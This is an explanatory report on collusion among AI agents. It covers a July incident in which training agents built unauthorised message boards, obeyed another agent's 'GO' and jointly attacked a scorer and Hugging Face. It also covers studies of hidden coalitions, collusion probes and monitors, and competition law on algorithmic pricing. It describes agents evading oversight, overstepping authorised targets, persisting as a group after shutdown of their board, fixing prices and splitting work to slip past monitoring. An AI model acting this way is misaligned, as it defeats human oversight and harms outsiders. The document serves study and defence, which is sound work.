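### Why they worked together

The agents' shared interest in passing explains much of their cooperation, without assuming any loyalty to each other. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping peers or strengthening the group. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classification in detail.

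This explanation works best for contributions that took little effort, such as posting a discovery, because an agent whose discovery helped others might benefit from what they found next. It works less well for agents that took orders or ended their own runs.

When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate while the collaboration tool was switched off, and training had reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data between agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour started because agents generalised from training in which working with other agents was beneficial.

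That is fairly good evidence that the model had learned to seek out other agents before July, but weaker evidence that teamwork training taught it to obey them. An agent that gets an answer from an unfamiliar agent may score higher on its own task, so individual rewards could reinforce the same behaviour.

In at least one clear case, an agent deferred to another agent that had no authority over it. The first agent had stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, because its user had asked it to attack something else. The other agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI reports that the first agent forgot its earlier doubts and reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

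According to Anderson, OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in this kind of deference. He also points to UK AI Security Institute tests in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs, though apparently less seriously. He argues that it would be less worrying if subagent training largely explained both cases than if models were learning to band together as a general strategy for earning reward. A developer could presumably change one kind of training more easily than it could remove a strategy that earns reward in many kinds.

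Other agents also clearly applied pressure. Morris (2026) suggests in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms, and the appeals to commitment and fairness resemble the way people keep each other in line. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

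That figure probably exaggerates the effect of pressure. Agents mostly found the board while looking for ways to cheat, as Anderson notes, so those exposed to peer influence were already inclined to misbehave. Participation also jumped after one agent showed that the attack could work. Hundreds of agents with the same problem might have joined once they learned this, even if nobody had urged them to.

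The agents' instructions and software made a large difference, whatever their training had taught them. OpenAI later tested how readily models compromise outside systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. The test didn't measure deference to other agents, so we can't use it to determine where that deference came from.

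To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give individual tasks to copies of a model with and without subagent training, and let them find messages from strangers. Some messages would ask for help that also benefits the agent reading them, and others for help that benefits only the sender. The researchers would also vary the agent's chance of passing its task and how insistent the messages were. If copies without subagent training gave up their runs just as often, OpenAI's explanation would be much weaker. If only agents with hopeless tasks did so, having little to lose would be the better explanation.

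### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and estimated that they covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the message board. They couldn't query the research model that dominated the attack. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

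OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the investigators published. It allowed thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased many others, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so their findings can't confirm OpenAI's account of it.

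Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved in the July message board had tended to set up unauthorised boards since at least May. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the discovery of another one in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). He expects more capable agents to create their own communication systems more often, which would help them form groups that nobody planned.

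### Switching off a group

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and doesn't try to get the button pressed. Any subagents or successors it creates must also obey shutdown commands.

Anderson reports that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when each agent in it is corrigible.

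A simple example, which isn't theirs, shows how this could happen. Three agents run a service, and each is instructed to restart any other agent that stops. A person needs a minute to shut down each agent. Each one obeys at once, but another agent restarts it within thirty seconds, so at least two of the three are always running. No agent resists its own shutdown, even after a restart. A single switch for all three would solve the problem, but only if the person knows which agents belong to the group.

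Something similar happened in July, although nobody was trying to shut the group down. The agent that started the message board passed its findings to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the work could continue after its own run ended. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July while repairing a system, before the leaders of its response understood what the board was, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

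Early on 12 July, by contrast, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, though the attack had also failed to find anything useful about the scorer. Losing many agents at once seems to have disrupted the group in a way that losing them individually had not.

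Corrigibility also requires a person the agent can turn to. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can always choose to ask a human for supervision. When one agent faces an adversary, its willingness to ask depends on its beliefs about the game and how rational the human is. The agents in July had no such option built into their task. One that came across the Hugging Face breach considered whether it could notify someone and concluded, "No user." A way to reach a person might have prompted some reports, but the agents that noticed they lacked one didn't look for an alternative.

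### Consultancies made of agents

A group of agents can also behave worse than its members even when none of them is an intruder. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with "AI organisations", in which agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. Both received the same 12 tasks and ran on the same model, which was Claude Opus 4.1 in the main experiment.

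In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based each of these on conduct that an American federal agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending by a bank that wanted to grow. In the other two, a software team had to build a product. One product was a system to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a team could save money by missing cases.

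On average, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, another model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because they refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. In a task about increasing sales of painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and the organisations 3.42.

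People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them found the same gap. Their scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.57), so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

When some agents in an organisation refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Suppose each of five agents would independently refuse a request 40% of the time. An organisation that works around refusals stops only if all five refuse, which happens about 1% of the time. Copies of one model tend to agree more than this, so the real difference between one agent and five would be smaller. But an agent's refusal still protects outsiders only if the others can't finish the work without that agent.

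Shen and colleagues also found that agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole problem, and that helpfulness between agents contributed to the gap. The finding about helpfulness fits the worry about teamwork training, but the study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show that such training made the agents too helpful to each other. Dividing up the work was enough to make the same model behave worse, and the common goal doesn't explain the gap because the single agents were pursuing the same business goal.

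The researchers don't claim that every model has this problem, and their main results come from a model released in 2025. They use "ethics" to mean following a developer's published principles, which leaves open whether those principles are right. They also tried having agents review the work, but that didn't close the gap.

Since the July attack, OpenAI has been building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it now rewards them for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. This training is a sensible response to agents that took "GO" from a stranger as permission. It would help much less at the consultancy, where every message came from a legitimate colleague and no single instruction needed to look wrong.

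## How hidden coalitions are measured

Researchers can look for hidden coalitions in agents' messages or in their actions, but each method misses cases. Agents may coordinate without putting it into words. In one simulated environment studied in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), agents colluded without being told to, and their messages revealed the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

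Reading one agent's record at a time is an even weaker way to detect hidden coalitions. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. According to Anderson, splitting up the work got it past Anthropic's monitoring.

Agents may also plan to collude and then not do it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told pairs of Kimi K2 agents to collude, but the agents often did not take actions that would have benefited them. *COLOSSEUM* calls this "collusion on paper". Combining the two kinds of evidence gives four cases.

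| | Actions favour the coalition | Actions don't |
|---|---|---|
| Messages show a plan | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| Messages show nothing | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

### Defining collusion

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gave an early mathematical definition of collusion. Under this definition, agents collude if they benefit at someone else's expense, even if they do so openly or unintentionally.

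One definition of collusion compares a new set of strategies with an old one. The new set is weakly collusive relative to the old if every colluder gets a higher payoff and every victim gets a lower one, with at least two colluders and at least one victim. It is strongly collusive if both sets are also equilibria.

The two sellers earn 16 each by competing and 18 each as a cartel, while the buyers' gain falls from 32 to 18. If the buyers count as players, the cartel is weakly collusive. It isn't strongly collusive in a single round, because each seller could earn more by raising its output. If the chance of another round is at least 0.53, the threat of a price war makes the cartel also an equilibrium, and therefore strongly collusive.

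The strong version leaves out some very stable collusion. For example, when a principal traces only 10% of errors, two reviewers who approve each other's work without reading it have no incentive to stop. But honest review is not an equilibrium at that rate, so mutual approval is only weakly collusive relative to honest review.

Whether behaviour looks like collusion can depend on what it is compared with. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI agent that tries to hack a data centre, a monitor that reports it and a human who shuts it down. Compared with staying silent, reporting benefits the monitor and the human at the hacker's expense. If reporting is the baseline instead, silence benefits the hacker and the monitor at the human's expense. The post concludes that no neutral definition will separate collusion from cooperation, and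 that people use the word "collusion" for cooperation they disapprove of.

One commenter replies that collusion is a secret agreement. This definition correctly excludes the monitor, since the human's side has nothing to hide. But it fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly. Many people have called that attack collusion, although Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. The definition is also too broad, since it includes harmless secret agreements such as planning a surprise birthday party.

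Rose and colleagues also criticize the 2023 definition for requiring known payoffs for every agent. Nobody knows whether language models have consistent preferences, and it isn't obvious that the agents in the Hugging Face attack ended up better off, since some of them gave up their own runs. Rose and colleagues therefore let an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. Under their definition, a group colludes if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and then all take harmful actions. Watching one another's past actions counts as communication, so sellers that match prices on a public board would qualify.

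Ideally, the definition would also require that the agents would not have taken the harmful actions without communicating. The researchers drop this condition in practice because testing it means rerunning events with messages removed. Without the condition, agents that communicated and then each did something harmful for their own reasons count as colluders. The definition is usable, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, which supports the LessWrong post's main point.

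### Tasks with a known score

Nakamura and colleagues make that decision in advance by using tasks with an explicit team score. Each agent controls some of the choices, and the score is the sum of local payoffs that each depend on only some of them. Agents exchange messages for several rounds and then act.

In one task, agents claim tickets on behalf of software engineers. The team gains points for each ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for duplicate claims. An agent with the right skills spends less effort on a ticket. In the second task, agents representing hospital departments schedule patients while one agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. For each patient whose treatment is fully scheduled, the team gains 1,000 points minus one point for each hour from arrival to completion. If a patient's treatment is not fully scheduled, the team loses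 500 points for each missing step. In the third task, agents schedule meetings.

Because the score has a formula, an auditor can calculate what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently, without running the models again.

Honest teams also fall short of the best score. In one transcript, a review ticket would cost one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent 1.12 points and another 1.75, while a testing ticket would cost them 1.57 and 2.45. The second agent suggests that the first take the review and offers to do the testing or a third ticket. If the second agent did the testing, the two tickets would cost 3.57 points in total, compared with 3.32 if the agents swapped them.

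*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measures such losses by comparing one model that has all the information for a task with two copies that each have part of it and must talk to each other. The tax is the single model's average score minus the pair's, and it was positive in the vast majority of cases tested. A shortfall from the best possible score is therefore poor evidence of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues compare the team's score under a suspected coalition with its score when the same protocol runs normally, and call the coalition Δ-collusive if its choices lower the score by at least Δ.

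### Loss and coalition advantage

Suppose a team of four normally scores 20 but scores 17 when A and B may be colluding. The loss is 3, so the pair is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 3. The loss alone doesn't show whether A and B gained anything.

The auditor calculates each agent's regret, which is the highest payoff the agent could have received by changing only its own choice, minus the payoff it actually received.

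| Agent | Payoff | Best it could have had | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (suspected) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B (suspected) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Coalition advantage is the others' mean regret minus the coalition's. Here it is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. (The four regrets add up to 6 rather than 3 because each assumes that the other three agents' choices stay the same.)

The two numbers don't always change together. If all four agents had a regret of 1.5, the team could still lose 3 points, but the advantage would be 0, which looks more like bad teamwork than a coalition. A careful coalition could have an advantage of 2 while the team still scored 20.

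Neither number proves coordination, because separate free-riders and a coalition of free-riders look the same on both measures. In the four-agent public goods game, suppose two agents keep their 10 units and two contribute everything. The keepers could not have done better, so their regret is 0, while each contributor would have gained 6 by keeping. The keepers' advantage is 6 and the group's total is 12 below its maximum, even if the two keepers never exchanged a message.

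Nakamura and colleagues therefore add a language model judge, GPT-5.4, which reads the messages and scores them from 0 (no collusion) to 5. It does this three times, with prompts about collusion in general, tampering with other agents' decisions, and persuasion or deception. The researchers then average the scores.

The researchers checked the judge against three people who each rated 36 transcripts. On the general question, the judge's ranking correlated with the human median at 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. On tampering and deception, it correlated at 0.37 and 0.42, and the people also agreed less with one another. Overall, the researchers found no significant difference between the judge and an individual human rater, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a difference. On tampering, for instance, the judge's agreement with the other raters was 0.42 and a human's was 0.66.

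### Nineteen models with a private channel

In the main experiment, the researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a channel that the rest of the team couldn't read. The instructions didn't mention collusion. The researchers compared the results with runs of the same tasks without the channel. In a further condition, they also told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward.

| Change from the runs without a channel | Channel only | Channel and prompt to collude |
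|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.89% of models | 78.95% |
| Judge score rose by at least one point | 10.53% | 78.95% |

Nakamura and colleagues define unprompted collusion as collusion by agents that were not instructed to collude, and they report in their summary that most models showed a propensity for it. That majority was 11 of 19 models (57.89%). If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in about half the models by chance, and it would rise in 11 or more about one time in three. The result for prompted agents is much stronger, because chance alone would produce 15 or more out of 19 only about 1% of the time.

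The paper's significance tests, in an appendix, support this. Across the 19 models, the private channel raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. It raised the judge's score by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so chance can't plausibly explain the increase. The researchers conclude that the channel reliably produced collusive communication but no reliable gain from the agents' actions. The percentages suggest nearly the opposite, because more models met the threshold for actions than for messages. However, the threshold for messages was a whole point, while any increase in advantage counted, however small.

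Half a point on the judge's scale is also hard to interpret, because a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. As an example of unprompted collusion, the paper gives a private message that would be good teamwork on the public channel. In it, one agent claims a poster task and writes, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!"

The researchers ran more tests on GPT-4.1-mini, which had shown a large rise in advantage. Over 50 paired runs, the private channel increased its advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for its earlier result. The result suggests that some models may exploit a private channel without any encouragement, but finding out how many would require a similar number of runs on each of the other 18.

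The models with the most suspicious messages did not have the largest advantages. The correlation between suspicious messages and advantage was −0.24 without the prompt and −0.14 with it, and neither was significantly different from zero. With only 19 models, a moderate positive correlation is still possible.

### Coalitions that leave the score intact

In the hospital task, a normal team score was weak evidence that there was no hidden coalition. A coalition that included the provisioner, which controls the shared supplies, could serve itself without visibly harming the team. When such coalitions were told to benefit themselves, whether discreetly or at the team's expense, the team's regret stayed in the same range as an honest team's, 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coalitions' own regret was 0.02 to 0.08, and they usually had a positive advantage.

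Coalitions told to do damage even at their own expense raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. An auditor looking only for agents that profit could overlook these coalitions, because their members did badly too.

Just asking a pair to maximise its joint reward increased its advantage more than giving it detailed advice on deception and manipulation. Colluders who claimed authority over the other agents, or offered them favours, sometimes both claimed the same attractive ticket, which more than doubled their regret in the worst cases.

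Monitoring the private channel worked well against agents instructed to collude. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 Mini, a monitor read the channel and posted what it flagged on the public board, and coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whatever its effect on others, so on an ordinary team it would also flag a lot of useful coordination.

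### When nobody knows who is colluding

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these measures. An auditor has to know who is in the coalition before calculating its advantage. Each agent makes only one decision per task, so the tasks leave out memory, delayed effects and collusion that develops over time. Most teams consisted of copies of one model. The private channel gave two agents both secrecy and more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone can read would help isolate the effect of secrecy, much as Cahyono changed one condition at a time.

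Not knowing which agents belong to a coalition may be the most serious limit in practice. A team of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible coalitions of two or more, which is 57 for six agents and over a million for twenty. An auditor who calculates every group's advantage will always find one that did better than the rest, because some agents are luckier than others.

Rose and colleagues treat detecting hidden coalitions as a statistical problem. A detector can look for the single most suspicious group or average the evidence over all possible groups. No method is known to be best in every case, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signs of collusion are.

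A monitor that checks repeatedly also gets more chances to raise a false alarm. One solution is to keep a running ratio of the evidence's probability under collusion to its probability under honest behavior. If the monitor raises the alarm only when the ratio reaches 100, an honest team has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, however often the monitor checks. If every message were twice as likely under collusion as under honest behavior, the alarm would sound after seven messages, when the ratio reaches 128. This guarantee requires knowing both probabilities, and it weakens when the monitor also has to work out who is colluding.

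Rose and colleagues looked for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, rather than in their messages. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations from simulated committee meetings and tested them on blackjack games in which colluders signalled to each other in code. For each of four models, the best method ranked a colluding game above an honest one at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples from the committee meetings, caught 11 of 20 colluding games. Since the best method varied from task to task, someone who had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The probes also worked less well on agents that colluded without being told to.

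*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that a probe could score well in the usual tests by detecting the instruction to collude, because every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. On the paper's own benchmark, one alarm caught 93% of cases in the round the instruction arrived, with 1% false alarms, but mostly by detecting which agents had received it. The study adds agents that get the same instruction and refuse. A probe that can't tell them from colluders would wrongly flag them, and would have no instruction to detect when agents collude on their own initiative.

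### Whether agents accept the means to collude

Another approach is to offer agents the means to collude and see which ones accept. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a private channel or secret strategic hints in two games. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and each agent was free to refuse. Ten of the twelve accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

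Some models were willing to collude much more often than they actually did. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of these alliances formed. An auditor who looked only at play would have seen almost no sign of GPT-4.1's willingness to collude.

Whether models accepted an offer also depended on whether it was described as unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer described that way. When the description didn't mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

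Zeng and Rudzicz infer that an agent that refuses an openly unfair offer isn't necessarily refusing the capability itself. This is right, but accepting a neutrally described channel is weak evidence that an agent wants to collude, since it may just expect the channel to be useful. Claude's refusals are also ambiguous, because it turned down fair tools that were available to every player. Qwen accepted the fair tools, so its refusals are better evidence that it objected to the unfairness.

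### Measures of free-riding

Free-riding has no single measure either. Qu and colleagues use the gap between agents' costs, while *Cooperation Without Adaptation* looks for contributions below a fair share. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) compares each member's effort with the socially optimal level. Contribution scores, such as the Shapley value, estimate how much each agent added.

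The measures disagree even about a job worth 1 that either of two agents could do at a cost of 0.4.

| Who works | Cost gap | Shortfall from the best total effort | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4 | None | 1 and 0 |
| Neither | 0 | One worker | 0 and 0 |
| Both | 0 | None | 0.5 each |

When neither agent works, only the shortfall reveals a problem, and it doesn't show which one should have worked. The Shapley values show which agents produced the result, but an agent with a low value may have been idle, unlucky or not needed. A useful audit would probably report all three measures, along with what each agent was able to do.

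Calculating an exact Shapley value requires a result for every subset of the team, which means 1,024 subsets for ten agents. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) uses Shapley values in simpler settings and otherwise has a language model read the discussion and estimate each agent's contribution. This estimate takes much less computation, but an agent that takes credit for others' work could mislead the model.

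*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates contributions from a single run. With four agents, this lowered its measure of cost by 93%, from 207.0 to 13.8. The comparison stopped at four agents mainly because the older methods already required too many resources. The saving should grow with the size of the team, but checking the accuracy of the single-run estimates also becomes harder.

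### What developers test

Developers publish far less about groups of agents than about single ones. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the system cards released with new models contained only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. An earlier card from Anthropic also has a section on multi-agent search, but lists it under capabilities. A capability test can show whether agents work well together, but not whether they will do so against someone's interests.

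Andon Labs measures conduct in the Arena by recording who proposes price-fixing and who accepts. The models' written output also often describes what they are doing. Claude Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant," and went ahead. These records would miss sellers that matched prices without discussing it.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. As OpenAI describes it, the evaluation tests what a model does with its own task, which covers the temptation behind the attack but not the coordination among the July agents, which recruited each other, took orders and shared what they found.

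OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Even in the same setting, a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. Among 1,200 such agents each running once, about 36 would be expected to fail, and if the agents could communicate, the others might follow. A group version of the test would give many copies the same impossible task and let them communicate, varying whether one of them has already gone beyond its target. Comparing their failure rate with the rate for copies working alone would show how much being in a group adds to it.

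## Who answers for collusion among agents, and what rules are proposed

An auditor can prove that agents kept prices high without proving that anyone broke the law. Competition law mostly punishes agreements between competitors, and agents can charge a cartel's prices without making one. The GPT-4 copies that Fish and colleagues tested could see past prices but never exchanged messages.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It requires a "meeting of the minds", as Daniel Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. A seller that watches a rival's price and decides alone to match it has made no agreement, even if both end up charging what a cartel would.

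EU law goes a little further by covering "concerted practices" as well as agreements, but companies may still adapt to what their rivals do. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had joined in if it knew of the message and neither objected publicly nor reported it. Proof that the operator had sent the message wasn't enough to show that an agency knew of it.

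The law tolerates price matching partly because a ban would be hard to obey. A court would have to tell each seller which price to charge instead. That tolerance was easier to accept when sellers struggled to keep prices high without talking to each other.

### Hubs, spokes and rims

Sellers can also coordinate through a shared supplier of pricing software. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, in which the supplier is the hub, its contracts with the sellers are the spokes, and an understanding among the sellers is the rim. If there is such an understanding, the arrangement can count as price-fixing, which US courts condemn without a detailed study of the market. Otherwise there are only ordinary supply contracts, which the courts judge by their effects.

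Two American appeals courts have considered the same hotel pricing software and reached different results. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes the difference to what the plaintiffs alleged. The plaintiffs lost the Las Vegas case, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2025. They had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with one another (the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy), and they did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

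In July 2026, the Third Circuit let a case about Atlantic City hotels go ahead. The plaintiffs allege that each hotel supplied current private data on prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors did too, and accepted about 90% of the rates the software recommended. Hotels could override a recommendation, but the software allegedly scored them on how often they did. The court made no finding on whether the allegations are true. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, sees an emerging consensus that such claims can survive when plaintiffs allege pooled private data and fail otherwise.

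The table applies this reasoning to cases from earlier sections. The last column is a rough prediction, since these sellers were simulated.

| Sellers | Private messages | Pooled private data | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 copies that saw only past prices | No | No | Probably lawful |
| Anthropic's agents matching prices on a public board | No | No | Probably lawful, unless their posts amounted to an offer and acceptance |
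| Anthropic's agents agreeing on price floors | Yes | No | Price-fixing, if the agents' agreement counts as their principals' |
| Sellers using one service that knows everyone's private data | No | Yes | A court may infer an agreement |

The buyers could lose the same amount in every row.

### RealPage and California's new law

The best-known American case involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the government's allegations and the settlement it proposed in November 2025. The government alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on leases and occupancy, which the software used to advise their competitors. It also alleged that the software's built-in "guardrails" tended to push rents above the competitive level.

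Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It may not obstruct landlords who want to reject a recommendation, and any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Newsday reported that RealPage pays no damages to the government and admits no wrongdoing.

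Private claims have cost the defendants more. Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a court has allowed a group of state attorneys general to pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords, while the federal government has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord. In the District of Columbia's lawsuit, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

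The settlement is a precise remedy for shared private data. It would do nothing about the GPT-4 copies, which needed only past prices.

The California Legislature's *AB 325*, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful to "use or distribute a common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. According to Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*, the term covers technology that two or more people use to process a competitor's data and influence prices. The law also bans coercing another business into adopting a recommended price. It applies to all industries, whereas New York's law covers only rents. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a companion law, SB 763, raises the penalties.

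AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. Plaintiffs have to describe facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains, they don't have to rule out that the sellers acted independently. This should help buyers get access to sellers' logs, which may be the only record of an agreement between agents.

Under California's law, two sellers whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm. But the main prohibition still requires a conspiracy, and Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law doesn't affect businesses using their own proprietary tools. A seller with its own pricing agent can therefore match rivals' prices as closely as before.

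### The deployer, the developer or the supplier

AI agents have no legal personality, so when agents with different principals make an agreement, someone else has to answer for it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the candidates as the developer of the model, those who fine-tuned and deployed the agents, and the operator of the platform.

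Glad holds the people who chose to use the system responsible, based on what they knew when they chose to feed it and rely on its results. A manager who knowingly uses an agent to fix prices is therefore as guilty as one who fixes them in person with a competitor. The difficult case is a manager who told an agent to maximise profit and never learned that it had joined a cartel. If liability depends on knowledge, that manager has a reason not to read the agent's messages.

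Prosecutors have little precedent for criminal cases over pricing algorithms. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that a 2015 case involving such algorithms ended in a plea deal, and that the Department of Justice considered criminal charges over rental software but brought civil claims instead.

EU law may make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. In another 2016 case, VM Remonts, an outside contractor had used one company's bid to prepare bids for that company's rivals. The Court of Justice held that a company can be liable for a contractor it doesn't control if it knew of the collusion, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. If courts treat agents the same way, a deployer that has read the Vending-Bench results would struggle to argue that a cartel was unforeseeable.

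There is also a good argument for holding developers partly responsible for the harm. A deployer can read its agent's messages and limit what the agent may agree to, but only the developer can retrain the model. When Anthropic removed the training it blamed for Opus 4.7's misconduct, every user of the next model got the change. But a developer usually doesn't know what a seller's product costs, so it can't easily tell a cartel price from a fair one. It would be more reasonable to hold developers liable for ignoring a known tendency to collude than for every cartel their models join.

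Suppliers of shared models are a separate concern because there are so few of them. The French competition authority's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global market for AI agents. If five rival sellers each picked a supplier at random in proportion to market share, at least two would share a supplier at least 94% of the time.

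Competitors can use the same AI provider without sharing data, but Glad points out that most providers train on users' inputs by default, so a model could become a hub if competitors knew it was learning from their confidential data. Business contracts often exclude customers' data from training, which would prevent this but would not stop copies of a model from reasoning alike.

### Penalties for agents that can be replaced

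Idowu and colleagues review the methods that people use against human cartels and ask how each could work on AI agents. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. A recurring problem is that most of these methods were designed for offenders who stay the same, but developers can copy, reset or retrain an agent.

A penalty deters collusion if the colluder expects to lose more than it gains. In the earlier example, three sellers each earn 60 a round from their cartel, or 600 over ten rounds. If regulators catch one cartel in five, the fine must exceed 3,000 per seller. A company can pay such a fine, but an agent has no money of its own. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest lowering its reward, taking away its tools or excluding it from the market, first temporarily and then permanently.

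Exclusion is a lasting penalty only if the agent can't return under another name. If its principal can launch a modified copy for 20, exclusion costs the principal 20 plus any sales missed in the meantime. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that changes 1% of a model's parameters and presents it as new, and they know of no accepted standard for when a changed model counts as a different one. A platform could avoid this by excluding the principal, provided it verifies who each agent's principal is.

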